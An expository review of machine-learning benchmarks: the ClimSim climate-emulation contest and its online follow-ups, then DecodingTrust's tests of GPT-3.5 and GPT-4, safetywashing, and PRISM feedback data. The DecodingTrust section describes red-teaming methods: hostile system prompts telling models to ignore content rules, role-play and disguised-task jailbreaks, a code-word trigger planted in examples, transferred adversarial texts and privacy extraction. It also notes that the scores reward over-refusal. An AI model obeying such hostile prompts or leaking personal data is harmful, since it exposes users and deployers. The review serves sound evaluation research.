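A drifting simulation can also reach states that were not in the training data. Yu and colleagues warn that predictions then get worse, which pushes the simulation further off course and can crash it. The training data come from a simulator that follows its own physical rules, so they contain few examples of how to recover from an impossible state.

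Developers cannot easily train a network to avoid this. Training works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. That is simple for a single prediction, but for a year-long simulation it requires derivatives that existing climate models, mostly written in the older language Fortran, do not provide. Zheng and colleagues describe the gap between what networks learn to minimise and what climate scientists want from them as an open challenge.

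### Five stable years

Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* that a network trained on ClimSim could run for years. Several of them had helped create the dataset. They used the low-resolution version with real continents and compared a multilayer perceptron, the plain network from ClimSim's baselines, with a U-Net. A U-Net summarises the atmospheric column in progressively coarser vertical detail and then rebuilds it, using shortcuts to preserve the fine detail.

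The team trained three versions of each design. Every simulation with a perceptron crashed within three months, while all those with a U-Net completed a year. Unless the team added rules about clouds, however, the global temperature error in the U-Net simulations eventually passed 10 kelvin. One simulation without these rules had large amounts of liquid cloud high above the tropics, where the air is too cold for liquid water.

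The remedy came from the simulator's own design. The nested cloud simulations keep track of total cloud water and use the temperature T to divide it into liquid and ice:

liquid share = (T − 253.16) / 20,

with T in kelvin. The share is 0 at any lower temperature than 253.16 and 1 at any higher temperature than 273.16. At 258.16 kelvin, for instance, a quarter of the cloud is liquid. Hu and colleagues had the network predict only the total and applied this formula afterwards. They also deleted all cloud above the tropopause, the level that storms rarely rise past.

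With both rules, the temperature error stayed around 2 kelvin all year. The team then simulated five years with two versions, stopping there because their computing centre limited jobs to 24 hours. Errors in the five-year average temperature were 0.99 and 1.21 kelvin. The error in average rainfall was 0.96 mm a day, about a third of the global average. The simulation had too little rain just north of the equator and missed the rarest downpours.

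The formula for dividing cloud water barely changed offline R², except for liquid cloud at high altitudes, so networks with similar scores produced both usable and unusable simulations. Extra inputs, such as the changes in the previous two steps, raised R² for almost every output without improving the simulations, but switching from the perceptron to the U-Net improved both R² and the simulations. Offline skill seems useful for rejecting weak networks but much less so for choosing among strong ones.

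### A climate model in a package

Yu and colleagues later released ClimSim-Online, the tool they had promised for this kind of test. It packages the climate model with the software it needs. A user trains a network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and saves it in a format that Fortran code can load. The package then runs the climate model with the network in place of the nested cloud simulations, and the user compares each month's averages with those of the original simulator. Yu and colleagues blame the difficulty of the older procedure for "many wasted graduate student hours" and for the shortage of published online results.

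Even a perfect network would not score zero error, because the simulator gives slightly different results each time it runs. The order of its parallel calculations affects rounding, and the resulting differences grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. The team ran the original simulator several times from the same starting point and used the differences between runs as the lowest error a network could be expected to reach.

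The package can run on a laptop because its grid is coarse, with columns about 11.5 degrees apart, or nearly 1,300 km at the equator. A network that passes this test may therefore still fail at the resolutions climate scientists use for projections.

### The 2024 contest

The contest ran for three months on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and accompanied a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to ICML's page for the workshop, *Machine Learning for Earth System Modeling*, the aim was to speed up progress on parts of climate modelling that specialists considered suitable for machine learning.

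Teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions. The score was the average R² over all the outputs, so a trace of cloud in the upper atmosphere counted as much as heating near the ground. CLIST's *LEAP* (2024), a copy of part of the leaderboard, lists scores of 0.79 for second place, 0.78 for 23rd and 0.69 for 212th. The team in 692nd place scored about −2 × 10¹¹³. Bad predictions of one nearly constant output could explain that score, just as a few dry places could explain the baselines' poor R² for rain.

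Hundreds of teams beat the strongest baseline, Hu and colleagues' U-Net. Many of the winning entries were weighted averages of several very different networks. Pandey (2024), in *AI for Climate Science*, describes the methods of two teams that included colleagues at the software company H2O.ai. The ninth-placed team gradually modified a transformer and trained it for more than 24 hours on four high-end gaming graphics cards. The tenth-placed team found that some networks predicted wind well and others predicted cloud well, so it weighted the networks differently for each output.

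Competitors also found a shortcut for liquid cloud in the stratosphere, where the networks predicted badly. They set its rate of change to

−q / 1,200,

where q is the amount of liquid cloud and 1,200 is the number of seconds in a step. This removes all the cloud by the end of the step. It is a reasonable assumption at that height, and Hu and colleagues' rule for deleting cloud above the tropopause has much the same effect. But the U-Net entered in the contest had negative R² scores for these outputs, so the shortcut may explain a good part of the winners' lead.

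### Ninety networks inside the climate model

In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, which a climate-modelling journal accepted in April 2026, Jerry Lin and colleagues tested whether the contest's ideas worked online. They trained six network designs, one from each of the top five teams plus Hu and colleagues' U-Net, in five configurations each. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which set a network's initial parameters, and ran all 90 networks inside the climate model.

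All the networks had the same training settings, used the formula that divides cloud into liquid and ice, and ran alone instead of as part of a weighted average. Under these conditions, the winners' large offline lead over the U-Net nearly vanished. The first-place design still had the best R² for every output, but by a much smaller margin than on the leaderboard.

The result suggests that most of the winners' lead came from choices such as averaging and data preparation, rather than from an unfamiliar type of network. The equal conditions removed those advantages, and the team did not retune the designs for the new settings, so the result does not mean that the winners had achieved little.

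| Configuration | What it changes | Result in the climate model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uses only inputs that contestants had | Every design was stable except fourth place's, which drifted |
| Confidence loss | The network also predicts the size of its own errors | One run of third place's design crashed, and one of fifth place's had large temperature errors |
| Difference loss | Training also penalises errors in the differences between neighbouring levels | One run of second place's design crashed in the fifth year |
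| Multiple representations | The network receives each profile scaled in three ways | Only the second- and fifth-place designs ran without problems |
| Expanded inputs | Adds recent changes, the effects of large-scale winds, and latitude | First place's design crashed within ten days, and only one of three runs of third place's finished |

Several kinds of network could thus run stably, which Lin and colleagues consider the main achievement. The expanded inputs raised offline R² for all six designs but had very different effects online. The fourth-place design, which had drifted in the standard configuration, had the lowest temperature errors with these inputs. The first-place team did not have them during the contest, so the crashes are not evidence that its original entry was bad, but they do show that extra information can improve a network's offline score while making it useless in a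 simulation.

The team also compared errors over five years with the best that Hu and colleagues had achieved:

| Variable | Reduction in the lowest error |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.1% |
| Moisture | 8% |
| Liquid cloud | 20.2% |
| Ice cloud | 17.6% |
| East–west wind | 12.9% |
| North–south wind | 20.3% |

No single run beat the earlier model on every variable. These percentages also probably exaggerate the gains, because each comes from the best of many runs, and the best of dozens of similar networks will usually beat the best of a handful by chance. For moisture, only one of the 90 runs, a U-Net trained with the confidence loss, beat the earlier record. The result for liquid cloud is more convincing, because seven runs beat the record and five of them used the fifth-place team's design, which accounted for only a sixth of all the networks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that three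 seeds per combination are too few for firm conclusions about which design is best.

### Errors that all the networks shared

The networks made very similar mistakes. Nearly all the simulations were too warm at high altitudes over the poles, and all had too little water vapour, particularly in the tropics. In the standard configuration, they also underestimated extreme rain. In offline tests, the networks made the air too moist near the surface in the tropics and too dry higher up, and these errors grew with the amount of rain.

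The six designs differ widely but make the same mistakes, so another design would probably make them too. One likely cause is missing information, since no network received data on how clouds are arranged inside a column. The expanded inputs, which give some indirect evidence of this arrangement, made extreme rain more realistic.

Some shared errors could instead come from the experiment. Lin and colleagues found the same errors in cloud changes in all 90 of their own networks, but not in the original predictions of the first- and second-place teams. They suspect the cause is their formula for dividing cloud into liquid and ice, which the contestants had not used. That formula also helped make the simulations stable, so it may trade some accuracy for stability. All 90 networks also used a training loss that gives large errors less weight than squared error does. This can bias predictions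 of very uneven quantities such as rain, although Lin and colleagues did not test for it.

### How much the outsiders added

Specialists had made much of the progress before the contest results were known. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation by Han and others that was stable with real continents, although it did not learn radiation and had temperature errors of more than 10 kelvin near the poles. Hu and colleagues' U-Net then simulated five years with a far more complete set of outputs. The formula that helped keep it stable required knowledge of how the nested simulator worked, so a contestant who saw only the inputs and outputs would have had trouble finding it.

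The contest brought in people and methods from other fields. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* has co-authors who work for Uber, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and the Japanese internet company DeNA. The winning design, the Squeezeformer, was originally for speech recognition and had done well in Kaggle contests on sign-language fingerspelling and RNA folding. The fifth-place design was both fast and accurate, and Lin and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for future work.

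Lin and colleagues say the results confirm their hypothesis that organised benchmarks can lead to measurable progress. Ideas from the contest did produce some record results, but the experiment had no control group. A fairer test would give specialists the same computing time to improve the U-Net without seeing the winning entries, and compare the results. Specialists might well have found some of the same improvements, but they seem less likely to have tried such a wide range of designs in three months. Lin and colleagues call the contest arguably the largest search of its kind for any component of an Earth system model.

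The choice of metric limited what the contest could achieve. CASP, the protein contest, scored predicted shapes that biologists could use directly. Average R² rewarded accurate single steps, and it gave entrants no reason to care about stability or speed. Three other ways of scoring might have rewarded more useful networks:

- **A penalty for systematic bias.** Lin and colleagues suggest adding one to the training loss. In a contest score, it would have made the errors that accumulate online more costly.
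- **A limit on computing time.** This would have discouraged large weighted averages of networks, which are awkward to run at every step. The number of parameters is a poor guide to speed. Fourth place's design had the second-highest number and was the fastest in the climate model.
- **An online test for finalists.** The 90 simulations took 3,833 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 43 hours each on average. Testing all 10,000 submissions at that rate would have taken more than 40 times as much computing as creating ClimSim, but testing 20 finalists would have taken under 900 hours.

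With an online score, a short test might have rewarded luck, because results vary so much between seeds, and competitors could have tuned their networks to one coarse climate model. The organisers would still have learned much earlier which ideas worked outside the test set.

### Later uses of ClimSim

The clearest example of the contest changing someone's methods is the work of Heuer and colleagues in Germany, who trained a network on ClimSim and ran it in ICON. They chose a design that processes each column both downward and upward, a type that had done well in the contest. They also adapted the winning team's idea of having the network predict its own errors.

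They used these error estimates to decide how far to trust the network. At each step, the model combines two predictions:

result = λ × network + (1 − λ) × conventional scheme,

where λ is the network's share. When the predicted error is large, the conventional scheme gets more weight. The network was least certain in moist, unstable air, where storms form. Heuer and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs during training, which made the simulations more stable.

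The combined scheme ran stably for 20 years on a grid of about 160 km, much finer than the one in the 90-network study. Several versions also matched observed rainfall better than ICON's usual scheme did. But the network replaced only the deep convection scheme, and simulations became unstable almost immediately when the team switched off ICON's own schemes for vertical mixing or cloud microphysics. Heuer and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Several of them had helped create ClimSim, so their work is better evidence that the contest's ideas spread than that the dataset attracted outsiders.

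A group at the University of Oxford has used ClimSim to study whether networks would work in a changing climate. *No Epoch Like the Present* proposes training networks on one season and testing them on another. To check that this is a sensible substitute for climate change, the group trained up to 200 perceptrons per region to predict monthly rainfall from the ERA5 weather archive. In three of four regions, the networks that did best after a change of season also tended to do best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. Leading networks for hybrid simulation got significantly worse when the season changed. The contest could not have revealed this weakness, because its test data came from the same unchanging climate as its training data. Hannah Christensen, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the 90-network study.

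Other researchers have made progress without ClimSim. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a network for cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets and ice crystals. The network trained on 12 days of data from a detailed ICON simulation and ran inside ICON for ten years. Microphysics is a narrower task than replacing an entire nested cloud simulation, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that long, stable simulations do not depend on one shared dataset. Lin and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Han and others in which a network trained only on present-day sea temperatures ran for a decade in a climate with seas 4 kelvin warmer.

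No project that used ClimSim has yet produced a component for an operational climate model. Lin and colleagues expect this to require a new dataset and perhaps a different kind of simulator. They want these to fill ClimSim's known gaps, such as the lack of data from other climates. They also suggest a new contest, this time with online testing.

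## DecodingTrust and the testing of language models' trustworthiness, 2023 to 2026

The ClimSim contest tested networks under easier conditions than they would face inside a climate model. DecodingTrust, which won the 2023 benchmark award, aimed to avoid a similar mistake with chatbots by testing most behaviours both under ordinary conditions and under conditions meant to make the model misbehave. It mainly tested the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has long since replaced both, so the results don't describe its current models.

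### Why researchers wanted a broad test

When GPT-4 came out, people were already proposing to use language models in medicine and finance, where mistakes can do serious harm. Samsung employees had typed confidential company code into ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues noted that existing tests of trustworthiness mostly covered one topic at a time, such as robustness or overconfidence.

Chatbots also had weaknesses that earlier language models did not have. A business that builds a service on GPT-4 writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone. The user types a request, and the conversation can include worked examples for the model to imitate. An attacker can tamper with any of these three inputs. Older tests such as RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 unfinished sentences, supplied only the request.

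A team of 19 researchers built DecodingTrust partly from public sources, including RealToxicityPrompts, two collections of moral scenarios and emails from the energy company Enron. They added hostile system prompts, statements of stereotypes and stronger attacks on text classification. A full run used about 536,000 prompts per model. It cost roughly $9,000 for GPT-4 and $500 for GPT-3.5, and nearly half of the GPT-4 bill went on tests that used misleading examples.

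The tests fall into eight groups, which the team calls perspectives: toxicity, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

### Toxicity and stereotypes

In DecodingTrust's toxicity test, the model continues unfinished sentences. Perspective API, an automated tool for detecting abusive language, rates each continuation from 0 to 1. The test uses 1,200 sentences that are especially likely to provoke abuse and 1,200 harmless ones, with 25 continuations of each. The toxicity probability is the share of sentences with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

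| Model | System prompt | Provocative sentences | Harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | none | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | ordinary | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | ordinary | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | hostile | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | hostile | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, unlike GPT-3, to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. This training seems to have greatly reduced abusive output under ordinary conditions. The hostile system prompt, an instruction to ignore OpenAI's content rules and be offensive, cancelled the improvement even for harmless sentences.

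A toxicity probability of 32% does not mean that a third of the replies were abusive. If every sentence were equally risky and the 25 continuations were independent, the chance *p* that any one of them was toxic would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.32,

which gives p ≈ 0.015, or about one reply in 65. The measure suits a company that worries about the worst reply among many, but it is far higher than the rate of abuse an ordinary user would have met.

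The team also wrote 33 hostile system prompts of four types: direct instructions, role-play, disguised tasks, and requests to answer in the form of a computer program. Direct instructions worked best on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer scenarios were harder for the models to follow.

DecodingTrust tests for stereotypes by asking a model whether it agrees with a statement about a group of people. The team combined 16 stereotypes, three wordings of each and 24 groups to make 1,152 statements, put each to the model 25 times, and measured the share of replies that agreed. They used three system prompts. The first was ordinary, the second permitted offensive statements in general, and the third urged the model to be biased against the group in question. Agreement was 35 percentage points higher under the third prompt than under the second for GPT-3.5, and 54 points higher for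 GPT-4. Both models agreed more readily with stereotypes about greed or leadership than with ones about terrorism or drug dealing, perhaps because OpenAI had concentrated on the most sensitive topics when training them.

### Three kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability to classify a text correctly after someone has altered it to cause a mistake. In one case, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" made GPT-4 misjudge whether a sentence was positive or negative. On AdvGLUE, an existing set of altered texts, GPT-4 classified 78% correctly and GPT-3.5 classified 67% correctly with the best of three prompts. The previous best was 66%.

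The team then built a harder set, AdvGLUE++, from texts designed to fool three open models, and tested OpenAI's models on it. GPT-4 got only 56% right on the texts designed to fool Alpaca, one of the three. An attacker could therefore develop such texts on a small, free model and use them against a large, closed one.

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to cope with material unlike the training data. The team rewrote film reviews in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible and checked whether the model still recognised a good or bad review. They also asked about news from early 2023, after the models' training data ended, when a reliable model should usually decline to answer. The score for the news questions is

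reliability = r + (1 − r) × a,

where r is the share of questions that the model declined and a is its accuracy on the rest. GPT-4 declined 73% of the questions and got 74% of the others right, so its reliability was 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.74 ≈ 0.93. GPT-3.5 declined only 36% and scored 0.80.

A model that declined every question would get a perfect reliability score of 1. In another experiment, the team added "I don't know" to the possible answers. GPT-4 then declined 37% of questions about 2020, which it should have been able to answer, and its accuracy on them fell from 77% to 61%. The score leaves out the 2020 questions, so it does not penalise this excessive caution.

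The third kind of robustness concerns misleading examples in the prompt. In one set-up, the prompt contained 16 negative film reviews, half of which included a meaningless code word and were falsely labelled "positive". When the team put the code word into test reviews, GPT-4 followed the false pattern 89% of the time and GPT-3.5 30%. GPT-4 still classified 95% of normal reviews correctly, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong. Some other examples that looked misleading were harmless. When the prompt included a near-copy of the test sentence with the opposite answer, both models generally did as well as they did without it, or better.

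### Privacy, ethics and fairness

The privacy tests measure how often a model reveals personal information. One uses about 3,300 names and email addresses from the Enron emails, which were probably in the models' training data. When given five examples with the same domain as the target, GPT-4 gave the correct address up to 48% of the time. When the examples had other domains, it was right less than 1% of the time.

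Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised addresses. The models probably had memorised some, but they could have guessed others, because people often form the part before the @ from their names. The models got that part right in about a fifth of cases even without the domain.

A second privacy test checks whether the model repeats details that someone mentioned earlier in the conversation. GPT-4 protected all 18 types of detail when instructed to in the system prompt, but revealed every type when given three examples of such leaks. In a third test, GPT-4 sometimes passed on a secret that someone had told it "confidentially", but kept one told "in confidence".

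DecodingTrust tests machine ethics by asking the model whether an action is wrong, then measures its accuracy and the share of wrongful actions it accepts. GPT-4 accepted 4% of 200 wrongful actions under ordinary conditions and all 200 under either of two hostile prompts. GPT-3.5 accepted 6% under ordinary conditions and no more than 34% under any single hostile prompt.

I hesitate to call this a failure of moral judgement, because the two prompts told the model to treat wrongful actions as acceptable, and GPT-4 did so. In a related test, the team added an excuse to each action, such as saying it was an accident or never happened, and counted an error if the model then accepted the action. But many people would also judge an accident less harshly.

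The fairness test uses descriptions of people in the United States in the 1990s. The model predicts whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For men and women, the gap that determines the fairness score is

M = | P(high income predicted, for men) − P(high income predicted, for women) |.

If a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, M, the gap between the two rates, is 0.2. The team gave the models 32 examples in which every man had a high income and every woman a low one. With these examples instead of balanced ones, the gap rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-4 and from 0.03 to 0.12 for GPT-3.5. The test set had only 200 people, so a difference of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

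### Why GPT-4 was easier to mislead

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard tests but was easier to mislead. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones.

The best evidence comes from another version of the code-word experiment, in which the task instructions described the false rule. Attacks on GPT-4 then succeeded 100% of the time, up from 11%, while the rate for GPT-3.5 rose only from 17% to 35%. Only the instructions had changed, so they very probably caused the difference. GPT-4 also protected personal details better when told to keep them private, which fits the same explanation.

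Other results fit this explanation less well. One hostile prompt in the ethics test misled GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. Another, which described the model as immoral, reduced GPT-4's errors on one set of scenarios from 35% to 16%. The excuses contained no instructions, yet they usually affected GPT-4 more. The two models also differed in size and training, and OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4. Training one model to follow instructions to different degrees would test the explanation much better than comparing two finished products.

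### What the averages hide

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues reduced each perspective to a score out of 100, with higher scores better. They also tested six open models, including the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

| Perspective | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47 | 41 | 80 |
| Stereotypes | 87 | 77 | 98 |
| Adversarial robustness | 57 | 64 | 51 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 74 | 88 | 76 |
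| Misleading examples | 81 | 78 | 56 |
| Privacy | 70 | 66 | 97 |
| Machine ethics | 86 | 77 | 41 |
| Fairness | 78 | 64 | 100 |

GPT-4 does better on standard tests, but GPT-3.5 beats it on six of DecodingTrust's eight trustworthiness scores, largely because those scores give a lot of weight to hostile conditions. The machine ethics score, for instance, averages two accuracies under ordinary conditions and two measures of resistance to manipulation.

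The stereotype score is the mean of three scores, one for each type of system prompt, and this mean can hide large differences among them. The table compares GPT-4 with Vicuna, a small open model.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Offence permitted | Bias urged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 93 | 40 | 77 |
| Vicuna | 82 | 84 | 77 | 81 |

Vicuna has the better average, but under ordinary conditions it agreed with 18% of the stereotypes, compared with 1% for GPT-4. Suppose a buyer ignores the middle column and gives the "bias urged" condition a weight of w. The models tie when

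99(1 − w) + 40w = 82(1 − w) + 77w,

so w = 17/54, or about 0.31. GPT-4 is the better choice if w is lower. A school that writes the system prompt itself might choose a low weight, while a company that lets strangers write system prompts should choose a high one.

Several of the scores also reward refusals, because a model that refused every request would produce no abuse, agree with no stereotypes and reveal no secrets. Llama 2 scored 99.8 on the news questions. A model that small could hardly have done so by knowing the answers, so it must have declined nearly all of them. A fairer comparison would also count how often each model refuses harmless requests.

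The appendix contains some minor errors. It gives the three privacy tests weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, but the published totals match a plain average. GPT-4's published privacy score is 66.1, while the stated weights would make it 67.2. The text also calls GPT-4 the best model at resisting misleading examples, although GPT-3.5 has a higher score. Anyone comparing a new model with the published privacy scores should first check which formula produced them.

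### Who used it and what came next

The clearest case of a company using DecodingTrust is in Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a report on a family of small language models. Microsoft's developers trained a model, ran several benchmarks, including DecodingTrust, and sent promising versions to colleagues who tried to provoke harmful replies. They then retrained the model to address the weaknesses these colleagues found. Because the benchmarks helped the developers compare versions, DecodingTrust may have affected which ones Microsoft released.

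Phi-3's developers ran seven of DecodingTrust's eight perspectives. For the eighth, toxicity, they preferred ToxiGen, which has 274,000 prompts, against fewer than 100,000 in DecodingTrust's toxicity test. Of the three Phi-3 models, the largest scored best on three perspectives, the middle one on another three and the smallest on one.

Microsoft warns that the scores mainly indicate how well a model understands risks, for example by recognising harmful text in a prompt, and not how safely it writes. This is accurate for the ethics and robustness tests but less so for the privacy tests, which check whether the model gives information away. Microsoft also dropped the toxicity test, which examines the model's own writing most directly, and used ToxiGen only to test whether models detect toxic text.

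The report gives an average 75% reduction in harmful output after several rounds of training, but this result is based on prompts from Microsoft's in-house attackers. Microsoft also had a researcher on the DecodingTrust team, so its use of the benchmark is weak evidence of wider appeal.

Later benchmarks covered languages and systems that DecodingTrust did not. *XTRUST* (2024) tests trustworthiness in several languages and criticises earlier work, including DecodingTrust, for covering only English. *TrustLDM* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order instead of writing from left to right, so an attacker can place text after the part to be filled in as well as before it. One model, LLaDA, gave harmful output in 3% of cases with no added text and in 90% with short additions on both sides. DecodingTrust similarly compares ordinary and hostile prompts, as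 do many security tests, so the idea may not have come from there.

TrustLLM, a competing benchmark from 2024, tested more than a dozen models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. *From Interpretability to Control* uses both benchmarks to classify the 144 papers that a workshop on trustworthy language technology published between 2021 and 2026. It takes its main categories from TrustLLM and uses DecodingTrust's finer distinctions to set the boundaries between them.

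The same review is further evidence that interest in these topics was rising without DecodingTrust. The workshop published no papers on robustness in 2021 or 2022 and six in 2023. Those six were almost certainly finished before DecodingTrust appeared in June 2023, because the workshop met that July. The review links the increase to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models, which is a far more plausible explanation than DecodingTrust.

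### Whether trustworthiness is one thing

"Trustworthiness" suggests a single quality that a model can have more or less of. DecodingTrust's own scores suggest otherwise. One can check by ranking the eight models on two perspectives and calculating Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

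| Model | Rank for privacy | Rank for machine ethics | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| MPT | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| RedPajama | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Vicuna | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Falcon | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Alpaca | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 126, so ρ = 1 − 756/504 = −0.5. Models that protected privacy better tended to do worse on ethics. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results show no sign of the strong positive correlation that a single underlying quality would produce.

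Wang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by publishing eight scores, which are best read as separate tests, and no overall total. They also acknowledge that toxicity, stereotypes, ethics and fairness are partly subjective, and leave checking the metrics against human judgement to future work.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. The workshop review combines DecodingTrust's toxicity and fairness categories, merges its three kinds of robustness into one, and adds explainability. The categories overlap even when they have written definitions. When a person and two language models independently classified the same 144 papers, all three agreed completely on only 87. Agreement was high for privacy but only moderate for machine ethics and safety.

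DecodingTrust's largest omission is truthfulness. The benchmark tests for invented answers only through the questions about recent news. The workshop had no papers on truthfulness in 2021 and 2022 and 27 in 2025 and 2026, more than on any other topic in those last two years. TrustLLM included truthfulness, so its list better matches what researchers later worked on.

### How the test questions age

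The news questions from 2023 have lost the most value as a test. A model with more recent training data can answer them, and because the formula gives correct answers as much credit as refusals, the model can score highly without recognising the limits of its knowledge. Questions about events after each new model's training would solve this, but developers would have to disclose when their training data end.

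Attacks also become outdated. AdvGLUE's attacks targeted an earlier generation of models, and by 2023 GPT-4 resisted them fairly well. AdvGLUE++ was harder because its attacks targeted newer models. Those models are now old too, so a high score today may only mean that the attacks no longer work.

Public questions can also end up in training data, and the Enron results suggest that one of DecodingTrust's sources already had. The moral scenarios were also public, so some of GPT-4's accuracy on them could come from memorization. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the training data.

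Wang and colleagues keep new prompts private and also have a way to generate them automatically. For toxicity, they had GPT-4 continue 1,200 existing provocative sentences, cut the results in half, and kept the most toxic second halves as new prompts. This quickly replaces leaked questions, but the new prompts were not equivalent to the old ones. Under an ordinary system prompt, GPT-4's toxicity probability was 19% on the new set and 31% on the original, probably because it refused more of the openly abusive prompts. Anyone who replaces the questions therefore has to retest older models before comparing scores.

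### Whether safety scores merely track capability

A more serious objection is the charge of safetywashing. To find out which safety tests mainly measure general ability, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared the scores of dozens of models. Two of the researchers, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had also worked on DecodingTrust. For chat models, the method was as follows:

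1. Collect the results of 26 models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, science and common sense.
2. Rescale each test so that its results have the same average and spread.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capability score.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the capability scores and each safety test, arranged so that higher always means safer.

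Two of the tests came from DecodingTrust's sources and one, AdvGLUE++, from DecodingTrust itself. The others in this table measure related things.

| Safety test | Related perspective | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral scenarios) | machine ethics | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | adversarial robustness | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | adversarial robustness | 0.46 |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 0.29 |
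| Three sets of hostile prompts | resistance to manipulation | −0.28 to −0.43 |

For comparison, ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. By this standard, ETHICS is hardly distinguishable from a test of ability. AdvGLUE is only slightly easier to distinguish, and the unaltered texts had a similar correlation of 0.62.

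The result for AdvGLUE++ is less clear. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. The uncertainty is probably greater, because several of the models are closely related. The study therefore cannot show whether the newer attacks separated robustness from ability better than the old ones did.

The objection is strong against the parts of DecodingTrust that test whether a model can recognise something, such as a wrongful action or the meaning of an altered sentence, but much weaker against the tests of behaviour under hostile instructions. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 but followed such instructions more often, and in the larger sample more capable models also tended to be slightly easier to manipulate. The larger sample gives modest support to DecodingTrust's best-known finding, because only one of the three negative correlations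 is statistically significant.

A test can be valid despite a high correlation. People still want models to recognise wrongful actions, even if larger models do it better. Ren and colleagues argue that if ordinary progress will solve a problem, safety researchers should spend their time on others. They also warn that a low correlation does not prove a test is good, since a badly designed test may correlate with nothing.

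A test that tracks general capability can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model, because the model's capability then stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will limit such tests to this use. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias that includes some questions with a clear answer to check reading comprehension. Scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

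Adding truthfulness to the list might not help. Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that the designers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would take little extra work if they had already tested a few dozen models.

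## PRISM and the question of whose feedback trains language models, 2024 to 2026

DecodingTrust tests every model on the same fixed questions, and its designers decided in advance what a good answer would be. PRISM, which won the NeurIPS track's award a year later, let its participants write their own prompts and rate the answers by whatever standard they liked. Participants also told the researchers a good deal about themselves. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much it matters who does the rating, because developers use ratings like these to shape how chatbots behave.

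### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to continue text. At that stage it can write fluently, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite. Developers add that tendency partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score r.
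4. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

The reward model's scores translate into a probability that a person will prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

The standard formula has no variable for the person who made the choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer will score blunt answers higher, so the language model can get the best score by being blunt with everyone.

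Early projects relied on few raters. According to a comparison by Kirk and colleagues, 28 US residents supplied more than 80% of the feedback for one widely used dataset from 2022. Another influential project from that year had 40 raters, and of those who gave their country, 44% lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh. Many datasets also lacked identifiers or background information for their raters, so nobody could check whether feedback from different people would have produced a different model.

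### A survey and six conversations

PRISM's participants began with a survey. They described their values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety. They largely agreed that answers should be factual and helpful, rating each about 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and covered the whole scale.

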